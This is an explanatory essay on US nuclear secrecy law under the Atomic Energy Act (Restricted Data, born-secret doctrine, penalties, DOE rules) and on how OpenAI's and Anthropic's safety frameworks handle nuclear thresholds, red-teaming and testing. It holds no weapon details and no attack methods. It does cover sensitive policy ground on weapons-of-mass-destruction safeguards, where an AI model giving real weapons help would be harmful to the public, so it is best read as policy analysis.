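# United States nuclear secrecy law and safeguards on AI models

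## What United States law keeps secret about nuclear weapons

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design, make or use a nuclear weapon is secret in the United States. The Department of Energy (DOE) administers the rules, which are unusually strict. Most secrecy law protects the government's own files, but the Act also covers information that a private person works out from public sources alone.

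AI models have learned a great deal of physics and engineering, and some developers have chosen to test whether a new model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and to add safeguards if it could. These rules may duplicate United States law, because a developer whose model reveals secret nuclear weapons information may already be breaking it. But Congress wrote the law with spies and leaks in mind, and it may not cover much of what an AI model could do. The answer depends largely on the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, and on what a person must have intended or known before a disclosure becomes a crime.

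### Secrets by decision and secrets by birth

Most American government secrets are classified under Executive Order 13526, the president's standing order on classification. An official with the right authority judges that a piece of information needs protection, and somebody marks the document. Such secrets are called National Security Information in the part of the Code of Federal Regulations headed *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*. The information is not classified until an official makes the decision, however much harm it could do. Its classification can expire on a set date or after a set event.

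Congress defined a category of nuclear information, called Restricted Data, by subject. Anything within that subject belongs to the category from the moment it exists, before any official has reviewed it. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret" or "born classified". The reasoning, according to Quist in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a longer study of security classification, is that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to the nation's safety that it has to be controlled immediately. If an official had to review the discovery first, control might come too late.

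The statute itself makes information Restricted Data, and Quist points out that, strictly speaking, officials can only remove information from that category. The statute applies no matter who owns the information. A chemist in a private laboratory can originate Restricted Data, and might even have no right to keep it without a security clearance. Producing it is not an offence, but the chemist could get into legal trouble by passing it on.

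Congress has kept the two kinds of secret apart in later legislation. For a 1980 statute on criminal trials, it defined classified information in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* as information that the government has determined to need protection, "and any restricted data". The second category would hardly be necessary if Restricted Data always depended on a determination. The Atomic Energy Act itself never describes Restricted Data as "classified", but Quist infers that it is from the Act's procedure for declassifying it.

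### The three parts of the definition

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects, according to the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982).

The first is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The U.S. Code defines an atomic weapon as any device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a weapon prototype or a weapon test device. The missile or aircraft that carries the device does not count if it is a separable part.

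The second subject is the production of "special nuclear material", the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium. A weapon needs these materials and they are hard to make, so the methods of making them are sensitive in their own right.

The third is the use of special nuclear material "in the production of energy", which includes its use in civilian power reactors.

The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act. It has no exemption for information that somebody assembled from library books or discovered without government help. It also does not specify who or what must have produced the data, and Congress had no reason in 1954 to consider whether it covers the output of an AI model.

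Read literally, the definition would cover a university course on reactor physics. Such a course falls outside it only because the government has declassified the material. The definition is deliberately far too broad, and officials make it tolerable by declassifying information. A fact is therefore Restricted Data if it concerns one of the three subjects and the government has not declassified it.

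### From wartime self-censorship to the 1954 Act

Physicists in America began keeping nuclear research secret before the statute existed, without being asked to by the government. After German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, these physicists saw that a bomb might follow, and some of them, particularly refugees from Europe, tried to keep results from being published. Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began pressing for this in February 1939, at first without success. By June 1940, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing papers on fission before publication and sending the sensitive ones only to a small group.

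Quist gives an example of what secrecy may have achieved. American scientists held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The example is a good case for secrecy, but it involved only a handful of laboratories where the important people all knew one another.

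The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build the bomb, replaced these informal habits with a strict rule that people learned only what their jobs required. Congress then had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep in peacetime. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of 20 December 1945, would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information", but nobody could find a workable line between the two. Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada, and members of Congress worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic secrets. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, controlled practically all information of both kinds.

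That first Act already used the term "Restricted Data" and defined it much as the law does today. The definition covered data on the "manufacture or utilization" of atomic weapons, on making "fissionable material", and on using it to produce power. The Atomic Energy Commission, a new five-member civilian body, could release only data that it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

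By 1954, American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower had promised in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology abroad. Neither was possible while all nuclear data stayed secret. The Act that Congress passed on 30 August 1954 kept the born-secret principle and slightly widened the definition of weapons data by adding the word "design". But it loosened the test for release by allowing the Commission to declassify data that it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Quist explains that almost any harm was a reason to refuse under the old wording, while "undue" lets the Commission weigh the harm against other considerations.

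Section 142 (42 U.S.C. § 2162) gives the Commission the power to release Restricted Data. The Commission must keep the data under continuous review and decide "from time to time" what it can safely publish. For data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, it needs the agreement of the Department of Defense, and the president decides if the two disagree. It can also move data into less strict categories without publishing them. Since 2013 it has been able to return some of those data to the Restricted Data category if they concern weapon design or foreign nuclear programmes.

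In the policy statement just before section 142, Congress wrote that the spread of scientific and technical information about atomic energy should be "permitted and encouraged" for the sake of science, industry and public understanding. The 1946 Act had mentioned only scientific progress. Congress has never repealed either this policy of openness or the policy of secrecy alongside it, and officials are supposed to serve both.

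Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and its powers over nuclear secrets passed to the new Department of Energy in 1977. The statute still uses the term "the Commission" throughout, but in the secrecy provisions it now generally means the department.

### Crimes, penalties and injunctions

The offences are in sections 2274 to 2277 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. They differ in whom they cover and, above all, in the state of mind a prosecutor must prove.

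| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone with Restricted Data communicates, transmits or discloses it to any person | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison; or a term of years, a fine of $100,000, or both |
| 2274(b) | The same | "Reason to believe" that somebody will use the data for either purpose | Ten years in prison, a fine of $50,000, or both |
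| 2275 | Anyone acquires Restricted Data | Intent, as in 2274(a) | As in 2274(a) |
| 2276 | Anyone removes, conceals, alters or destroys Restricted Data that belongs to government-backed atomic work | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life in prison; or a term of years, a fine of $20,000, or both |
| 2277 | A present or former official, soldier, contractor or licensee, or an employee of a contractor or licensee, knowingly gives Restricted Data to a person with no right to it | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted and the recipient unauthorised | A fine of $12,500 |

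Section 2274 is the most important section for a private person or company. It applies to anyone who holds Restricted Data "lawfully or unlawfully", and it covers disclosure of a document, a sketch, a plan or simply "information". It also covers attempts and conspiracies to disclose. The recipient can be "any individual or person", not just a foreigner or a spy.

The two parts of section 2274 differ greatly in practice. Under the first, the prosecutor must show that the defendant meant to hurt the United States or help another country. Under the second, it is enough that the defendant had "reason to believe such data will be utilized" for either purpose. A scientist who means no harm and publishes because the public ought to know could still be guilty under the second part if the likely use was plain. However, the reason to believe must concern the harmful use of the data, and a vague awareness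 that the subject is sensitive does not obviously meet that test. The phrase "will be" also sounds more demanding than "could be".

As written, the law is more lenient toward people who receive weapons information than toward people who share it. Section 2275, which covers receiving, has no "reason to believe" provision, so a student who collects weapons information out of curiosity commits no crime under it.

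Section 2277, by contrast, does not require intent or reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. It requires only knowledge or reason to believe that the data are Restricted and that the recipient has no right to them. But it applies mostly to insiders, and the penalty in the U.S. Code is a fine too small to matter to a large company. Its conspiracy clause begins with a new "whoever", so it may also cover an outsider who conspires with an insider. An outsider who carelessly discloses Restricted Data, with no reason to believe that the data will be used against the United States or for a foreign nation, does not clearly violate either section.

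Until 1969, the most serious of these offences could be punished by death. In 1999 Congress raised the fine in section 2274(b) from $10,000 to $500,000, and a year later it cut the fine to $50,000 and backdated the change. Prosecutors have ten years to bring a case under sections 2274 to 2276. The U.S. Code requires the Federal Bureau of Investigation to investigate every suspected violation. Only the Attorney General can start a case, so private citizens and state governments cannot enforce these provisions.

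Punishment comes only after a secret is out, but section 2280 also allows the government to seek a court order to prevent a disclosure. If DOE judges that somebody "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General can ask for a temporary or permanent order to stop it, which the court "may" grant under the wording in the U.S. Code. This power covers breaches of the Act and of DOE's regulations and orders.

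Such an order against a publisher is a prior restraint, a government or court order that stops speech before publication. American courts are very reluctant to allow these. The government obtained one in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the suit after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Quist, writing after mid-2001, counted it as the only time the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

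### What the Department of Energy's regulation adds

DOE's detailed rules for classifying and declassifying Restricted Data are in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. DOE first issued them in 1998, and neither it nor its predecessors had put such rules into a regulation before. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) rewrote them on the basis that the Act gives DOE authority over Restricted Data across the whole government.

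New information that fits the statutory definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of DOE's Office of Classification rules on it. The director's test, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, is narrower than the statute because the information must concern one of the three subjects and its release must also "reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security". The director has to consider whether the information would significantly help an adversary or would help terrorists, whether publication would benefit public debate or the economy, and whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

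Quist thought an earlier version of this last rule, from 1998, was legally doubtful. Congress has already classified everything within the definition, so on his reading an official in doubt cannot decline to classify information and can only declassify it under the Act's test. His point is fair, but the department kept a similar rule, perhaps because it had little choice. Under a literal born-secret regime, someone would have to declassify every new result in reactor physics one at a time.

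The regulation also lists what is presumed secret and what is presumed open, and these lists are the best public guide to how the two are divided. Detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, even for weapons long out of service, and so are the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material. Basic science, most civilian reactor technology, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how production processes work are presumed open. The lists therefore mostly separate general information from detailed information. However, the director can classify a new finding in a field that DOE opened long ago, unless the finding has already spread widely in the open literature.

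#### Information from private sources

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated Restricted Data, meaning data from people who work outside government and without access to its secrets. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the task. DOE must then publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, but the notice need not reveal any details. The Secretary made the first decision under the 1998 version of this rule on 26 June 2001, finding that certain private information on SILEX, a laser method of separating isotopes, was Restricted Data.

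It is unclear how this fits with the idea that Restricted Data is born secret. The Secretary's signature may only confirm a status that the information always had, or private work may be unrestricted until the Secretary signs, in which case it is not born secret. The statute supports the first reading, since its definition has no exception for private work and a department cannot repeal an Act of Congress by regulation. The regulation suggests the second, because it has DOE "classify" private information as though it were unclassified before. A defendant in a criminal case could fairly ask how anyone was to know that a document was Restricted Data when neither of the two officials able to classify it had done so.

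Formal decisions have been rare, and for a long time the government mostly got what it wanted by asking. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to give up their private research on gas centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, and they did. These episodes show that the law had force without trials, but that this depended heavily on there being few people to ask and on all of them agreeing.

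#### Leaks and the duty not to comment

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, though the Department of Energy will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. Information in public libraries and on websites may therefore still be Restricted Data.

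People with access to Restricted Data who find it in public sources "must not confirm or expand upon the classification status or technical accuracy" of the material. The worry is that an expert's comment can do more damage than the leak. If a website carries ten accounts of a component and only one is correct, a cleared scientist who identifies the correct one reveals the secret.

The rule makes sense, but it means that a private author cannot find out informally from the people who know whether a passage is accurate, or even whether it is secret. An AI developer has the same problem with its model's answers. Its staff may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from one that is confidently worded but wrong, and a friend at a weapons laboratory is not allowed to help them.

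#### A proposal to let the regulation expire

Part 1045 came under review in 2026. An executive order of April 2025 had required DOE to put expiry dates into many of its energy regulations. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued on 29 May 2026 to do this, would have made Part 1045 lapse after five years unless the department extended it. Most of the other regulations on the list would have had one year. Those on classified information got longer because the Secretary judged that the department's ability to protect people, materials and information was at stake.

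The rule never took effect. DOE withdrew it on 9 July after public objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal, the companion version of *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), was still pending then. If the regulation expired, nuclear secrets would not become public, because the definition and the penalties are in the statute. Expiry would remove the regulation's more moderate parts, including the Secretary's personal role in private cases and the rule on significant doubt, as well as the duty not to comment.

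### The lesser categories

The most important category of sensitive nuclear information outside Restricted Data is Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Defense move information into this category when they agree that it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. The armed forces could hardly work with this information if it stayed Restricted Data, which requires special clearances that most soldiers do not hold. DOE's *Formerly Restricted Data* notes that the limits on sending it to other countries still apply. DOE can also take information about foreign nuclear programmes out of Restricted Data by agreement with the Director of National Intelligence.

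Congress extended control to some unclassified information, called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, by adding section 148 to the Act. Quist dates the addition to 1981, while the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* dates it to 1982. The department attributes the change to the growth of terrorism and to the growing supply of technical means, "including information in the public domain", that terrorists could use. This concern closely resembles the present one about AI.

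| Category | What it covers | How information enters it | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Weapons, special nuclear material and its use for energy | By falling within the statutory definition | Yes, until DOE declassifies or moves it |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Mainly the military use of nuclear weapons | DOE and the Department of Defense jointly move it out of Restricted Data | Yes |
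| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Certain sensitive but unclassified information on atomic energy defence programmes | Under DOE regulations that section 148 requires | No |

### The terms used for AI models

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and they store what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it give dangerous help. A classifier is an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign so that the developer can block or investigate them; the term is unrelated to classifying documents as secret. A nuclear threshold is a developer's or regulator's rule that requires safeguards if testing shows that a model can help with nuclear weapons. Developers often include it in a broader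 rule on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Atomic Energy Act complicates red-teaming for nuclear weapons, because judging a model's answers properly takes people who know the secrets, and many of them work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, or for its laboratories.

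## The case that existing law is enough

There is a good case that nuclear thresholds for AI models are redundant. Congress has already made the dangerous knowledge secret, governments control the material needed for bombs, and only officials who know the secrets can tell how dangerous a model is. The leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have both removed nuclear weapons from the thresholds in their safety policies, which might suggest they agree.

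### Why a company's threshold might add little

Much of the information needed to get from public physics to a working weapon is Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act protects with long prison terms and court orders. A developer whose model gave users weapon designs might face these penalties, so it has a strong reason to prevent such answers even if it has no nuclear policy. The Act is also harder to change than a company's policy, because only Congress can repeal it.

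A complete and correct design would still leave its owner without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments guard both, and making either one takes a large plant that is hard to hide. An AI model cannot supply the material, and a small group that lacks it gains little from better instructions. (Critics of secrecy start from the same fact and conclude that the secrets themselves matter less than people think.)

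A company also struggles to find out whether its model has crossed a nuclear threshold, because staff without clearances can only write test questions from public sources. A model could do well on such a test and be no use to a bomb-maker, or it could produce seriously dangerous information that no examiner recognised. A company that tried to write a better test might create Restricted Data.

Publishing the result would also be awkward, because a developer that announced its model had crossed the nuclear threshold would be telling everyone that the model's answers were worth extracting. DOE forbids people with clearances to comment on the accuracy of leaked material for much the same reason. The NNSA knows the right answers and can keep its findings secret, so on this view it should judge the model and the company should follow its advice.

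Finally, people who can test models for dangerous abilities are scarce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models, defends focusing on a few risks as a way to avoid "spreading ourselves thin". If a criminal statute already covers nuclear secrets, a developer might do more good by working on dangers that no such statute covers.

### The contrast with biology

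Biology has no counterpart to Restricted Data, because no statute makes a biological discovery secret from the moment somebody makes it. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a biologist working with private money discovers how to make a virus spread more easily, the order gives them no power to classify the result. Federal law does, however, punish people who develop or possess biological weapons, and it restricts who may hold certain dangerous pathogens.

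Biologists publish a great deal that a weapon-maker could use, and AI models are trained on it. A developer whose model explains this material clearly to a beginner breaks no secrecy law, however dangerous the explanation. A company threshold for biological weapons therefore fills a gap in the law, while a nuclear threshold overlaps with a statute that carries a life sentence. The law has the same gap for chemical weapons, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept thresholds for them.

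Openness also makes biological risk easier to study. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe dangers from AI, describes tests that cover five stages in making a biological weapon. Experts in the field wrote the tests, which include questions on how to fix problems in laboratory work. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its own policy in February, it mentioned an extensive laboratory trial it had supported to find out how much its models help. No private company could run the equivalent trial with plutonium or lawfully hire weapon designers to write the questions from memory.

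This legal contrast is the best argument for treating the two dangers differently. It does not establish that the companies had it in mind.

### OpenAI's Research Category

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It focuses mainly on a few areas, called Tracked Categories, in which it tests every model the framework covers. Since version 2, dated 15 April 2025, these have been biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

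The same version moved nuclear and radiological weapons into a new group called Research Categories, which have no thresholds. An area must meet five criteria to be a Tracked Category. OpenAI based these criteria partly on a similar framework by Meta, and it did not explain how each one applies to nuclear weapons.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How nuclear weapons appear to fare |
|---|---|---|
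| Plausible | It can identify a causal path by which frontier AI enables severe harm | Doubtful, because physical barriers block much of the path |
| Measurable | It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm | Not met outside a classified setting |
| Severe | A plausible scenario in the area would cause severe harm | Met |
| Net new | People could not bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost, or with that actor's means | Probably met for a small group, less clearly for a state |
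| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | Met |

The main obstacle seems to be measurement. OpenAI says a Research Category either needs more study before anyone can measure it rigorously, or poses no direct risk but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. A model that helps somebody build a nuclear weapon plainly poses a direct risk, so the second description does not fit.

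The company's explanation also supports this case. The company accepts that basic information on weapon design is public, but says that the knowledge needed for a working weapon is "significant, and classified", and that a weapon-maker would also need fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. It concludes that the resources required and the "legal controls around information and equipment" prevent anyone from fully studying nuclear weapons development outside a classified context.

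OpenAI is still concerned about a model that would let somebody build a radiological weapon, or get a nuclear weapon or greatly speed up the development of one, "while remaining undetected". Secrecy matters because other governments would have no chance to stop a programme they didn't know about. If a model had this capability, OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling". Meanwhile, it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons and tests whether they do.

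The move still makes a practical difference. If a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release. For nuclear risks, the framework lists only a "potential response" and does not specify how much help from a model would trigger it.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the explanation almost word for word. OpenAI wrote it to comply with Californian and European rules on advanced AI, and it includes nuclear attacks among the risks the company assesses. However, only the lowest of its three tiers for CBRN weapons readily fits nuclear help. A model in that tier offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts some minor help. Tier 2 begins when a model can help a novice create "known biological or chemical threats". Tier 3 begins when a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a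 biological agent, or can produce a biological threat from start to finish by itself. A model that gave a novice an accurate bomb design would not clearly reach Tier 2 or Tier 3.

Uncertainty alone cannot explain why OpenAI wrote no nuclear tiers. It wrote three tiers for the danger that humans lose control of an AI system, though it calls most of that scheme exploratory. It could have done the same for nuclear risks, perhaps leaving the details to the government.

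### Anthropic's unexplained change

Anthropic used to have explicit thresholds that covered nuclear weapons. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, set two thresholds for all CBRN weapons together. A model crossed the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic then had to apply stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. CBRN-4, added that March, concerned models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

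CBRN-4 fits nuclear weapons better than CBRN-3 does. A state can build an enrichment plant and may lack only expertise, but a few graduates with a good weapon design have no obvious way to get the fissile material.

Anthropic had begun to focus on biological weapons before it narrowed its policy. It turned on the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3. The protections covered certain tasks related to all types of CBRN weapons, but Anthropic explained in a later post on biological risk that much of the early work had gone into biological weapons because of their potential consequences.

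The thresholds disappeared with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February. That version has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones, but none for nuclear or radiological weapons. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, also has no nuclear or radiological threshold. Its threshold for AI that automates research mentions "weapons development" as a field where rapid progress could threaten international security, but Anthropic says that for now its tests under that threshold cover only research on AI itself.

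Anthropic has given no reason for the change in any of these versions, their lists of amendments, or its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic explained the rewrite as a whole by saying that tests had proved less conclusive than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and a single company could not meet the highest security standards alone. None of these reasons concerns nuclear weapons in particular.

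Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the company had removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without explanation. They guessed that it had come to think these risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

An appendix to the February risk report offers some support for their guess. Anthropic lists its general criteria for choosing which dangers to put first:

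- The possible damage is large and reasonably likely.
- AI clearly adds to the danger that other technologies already create.
- The scenario looks realistic in the light of history, so rare kinds of attack rank lower unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
- Early warning is hard to get, which makes prevention more important.

Nuclear terrorism would score poorly on historical precedent, since no group outside a government has ever built a nuclear weapon. It might also give more warning than a biological attack, because someone may notice missing material. This reasoning is a reconstruction, because the appendix does not apply the criteria to nuclear weapons. Low severity can hardly be the reason, since Anthropic kept its thresholds for chemical weapons, and a nuclear explosion in a city could kill more people than any chemical attack has.

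Although Anthropic dropped its voluntary nuclear thresholds without comment in February 2026, it still assesses nuclear risk. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets out how it meets California's law on advanced AI and other regulations. Shortly before that law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the framework covered nuclear and radiological threats and included tiers for evaluating models. It described its Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary view of best practice, which could go beyond the law or differ from it. It also praised the law because it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety practices.

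Anthropic's proposals for legislation may have shifted in the same way. In 2025 the company wanted Congress to make developers publish how they handle serious risks, including nuclear ones. In June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it proposed a law built around four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. The list omits chemical weapons as well as nuclear ones, so a judgement about priorities explains the nuclear omission better than a judgement about nuclear secrecy law.

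### What the policies imply about the law

Neither company argues in these documents that the Atomic Energy Act makes a nuclear threshold unnecessary. Anthropic gives no reason at all. OpenAI mentions legal controls as part of its explanation of why outsiders cannot study the problem fully. That explanation concerns what a company can measure and does not address whether the law would stop a model from revealing Restricted Data. OpenAI's plans are also consistent with viewing the problem as unsolved, since it promises to develop its account of the threat, improve its measurement methods and consult national security officials.

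OpenAI does consider secrecy a partial protection. If the essential knowledge is classified, it should mostly be missing from a model's training data, and a model cannot repeat information that was not in its training data. This is probably true and important, but it protects only against repetition. In the same framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, and that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". Such a system might derive some of what the government has classified, so this protection weakens as models improve.

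Radiological weapons are another reason to doubt that these policies endorse the law. They spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Some suitable materials, used in hospitals and factories, are neither plutonium nor enriched uranium, and the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules do not obviously cover instructions for spreading them. If the companies were relying on those rules, they should have kept thresholds for radiological weapons, but OpenAI moved both nuclear and radiological weapons out of its Tracked Categories, and Anthropic dropped both. OpenAI says it will put nuclear risks first because they are likely to be much more severe, a reason unrelated to secrecy.

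Risk is hard to measure, but Anthropic and OpenAI usually treat doubt as a reason for more caution. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes done the same when it could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold. When Anthropic's quick biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low and slower studies gave ambiguous results, the company applied the safeguards anyway. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot measure nuclear risk should apply nuclear safeguards until someone with access to the secrets says they are unnecessary.

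Anyone who defends having no threshold must therefore believe that the risk is low for some other reason. The most convincing reason, at least for small groups, is that bomb material is scarce. This is less convincing for a state that has the material or can make it, which is the case CBRN-4 covered.

Only the government can judge the risk, but developers can still keep thresholds. A developer could promise to submit each leading model to the NNSA before release and to act on what the agency finds. It could keep that promise without knowing any secrets. The promise would also go beyond existing law, because the Atomic Energy Act does not require anyone to have an AI model tested.

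## The case that existing law is not enough

The main reason to want separate nuclear thresholds is that the Atomic Energy Act punishes people who disclose nuclear secrets but does not require an AI developer to find out whether its model could reveal any. Other reasons are that the Act's crimes depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe, its secrecy rules cover only part of the help a weapon-maker would want, and a private company cannot count on an advance ruling about what is secret. California, New York and the European Union have AI rules that name nuclear weapons, but these rules require less than one might expect, and the Act may override some state rules on the subject.

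### What the Act leaves out

#### No duty to look

The main offence, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, is committed when someone "communicates, transmits, or discloses" the data, or attempts or conspires to do so. A developer that releases a powerful model without testing it on nuclear questions has not obviously broken any rule. If a user later extracts a weapon design, prosecutors may investigate, but the design will already have leaked.

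Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers who work on AI and law, write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer if they suspect that its model is disclosing sensitive nuclear information. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an order to stop a disclosure. But both powers are useful only once an official suspects a particular model, and without testing, officials may have no reason to suspect one.

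#### Reasons not to look

The Act may discourage testing, because the lesser disclosure offence depends on what a developer had reason to believe. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it thought models were "substantially closer" to posing real cyber and CBRN risks. Zhang and Henderson argue that the government could use warnings like this to show that a developer had reason to believe its model's output could do harm. By the same logic, a company that tests its model and gets a bad result is in a worse legal position than one that never tests.

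Courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. But a prosecutor would have to show that the company strongly suspected the problem and chose not to check. An AI company is more likely to be careless, and the Act's offences barely cover carelessness. A rule requiring every leading developer to test its models would remove the advantage of not knowing.

#### Help that is not secret

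Instructions for radiological weapons probably fall outside the secrecy rules because the Act's definition of Restricted Data does not mention byproduct material, which includes many of the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Energy Act and Related Legislation* lists source, special nuclear and byproduct material separately.

Somebody who wanted a nuclear weapon would also need a great deal of help that has little to do with physics, such as finding suppliers, getting equipment past export controls and keeping the project hidden. An AI model could help with all of this without any secret in its training data. The phrase "all data concerning" the manufacture of atomic weapons is broad enough that a prosecutor might try to apply it to such advice, but most of the advice is ordinary commercial knowledge that nobody treats as secret. This help could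 matter a good deal to a state that has capable scientists and needs to deceive foreign inspectors.

Other criminal laws cover some of this conduct. For example, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, including a radiological one, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one. A company with hundreds of millions of users will rarely know what any one of them is planning.

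#### No ruling in advance

Disclosing Restricted Data can bring a long prison sentence, yet the Act gives a private developer no right to learn beforehand whether a given answer is Restricted Data. DOE's public lists separate detailed designs from general descriptions but don't define the boundary between them. Government scientists who know are not allowed to comment. Zhang and Henderson think that private conversations with officials "might work for a handful of big labs", but that smaller companies will soon build models that raise the same questions and will need a proper procedure.

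LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, has a similar complaint about federal power over AI in general. In a commentary on a 2026 bill, it objects to using older legal powers that weren't written for frontier AI and that deny companies due process. That objection only partly applies to the Atomic Energy Act, because the government has to ask a judge for an injunction.

The government also has a good reason to be vague. If it published an exact line between safe and dangerous details, it would tell weapon-makers which details matter. That is a reason to keep the answers secret, but DOE could do so and still give every developer an office to ask.

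### Rules that name nuclear weapons

| Rule | What it requires on nuclear risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developers would have been liable for mass casualties from CBRN weapons that their models helped people make or use | Never law: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with a nuclear weapon | In force since January 2026 |
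| The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign it must assess CBRN risks and keep them acceptable | Voluntary, but it is a way to meet duties under the EU AI Act that have applied since August 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, much as in SB 53 | Not yet in force: Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

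SB 1047 was the most demanding of the four. As Zhang and Henderson read it, a developer would have been liable if its model produced new or non-public CBRN information that led directly to mass casualties. Critics objected that states should leave national security to the federal government.

SB 53 is much milder. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law's definition of these risks, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a nuclear weapon. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).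 The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from those that do not comply.

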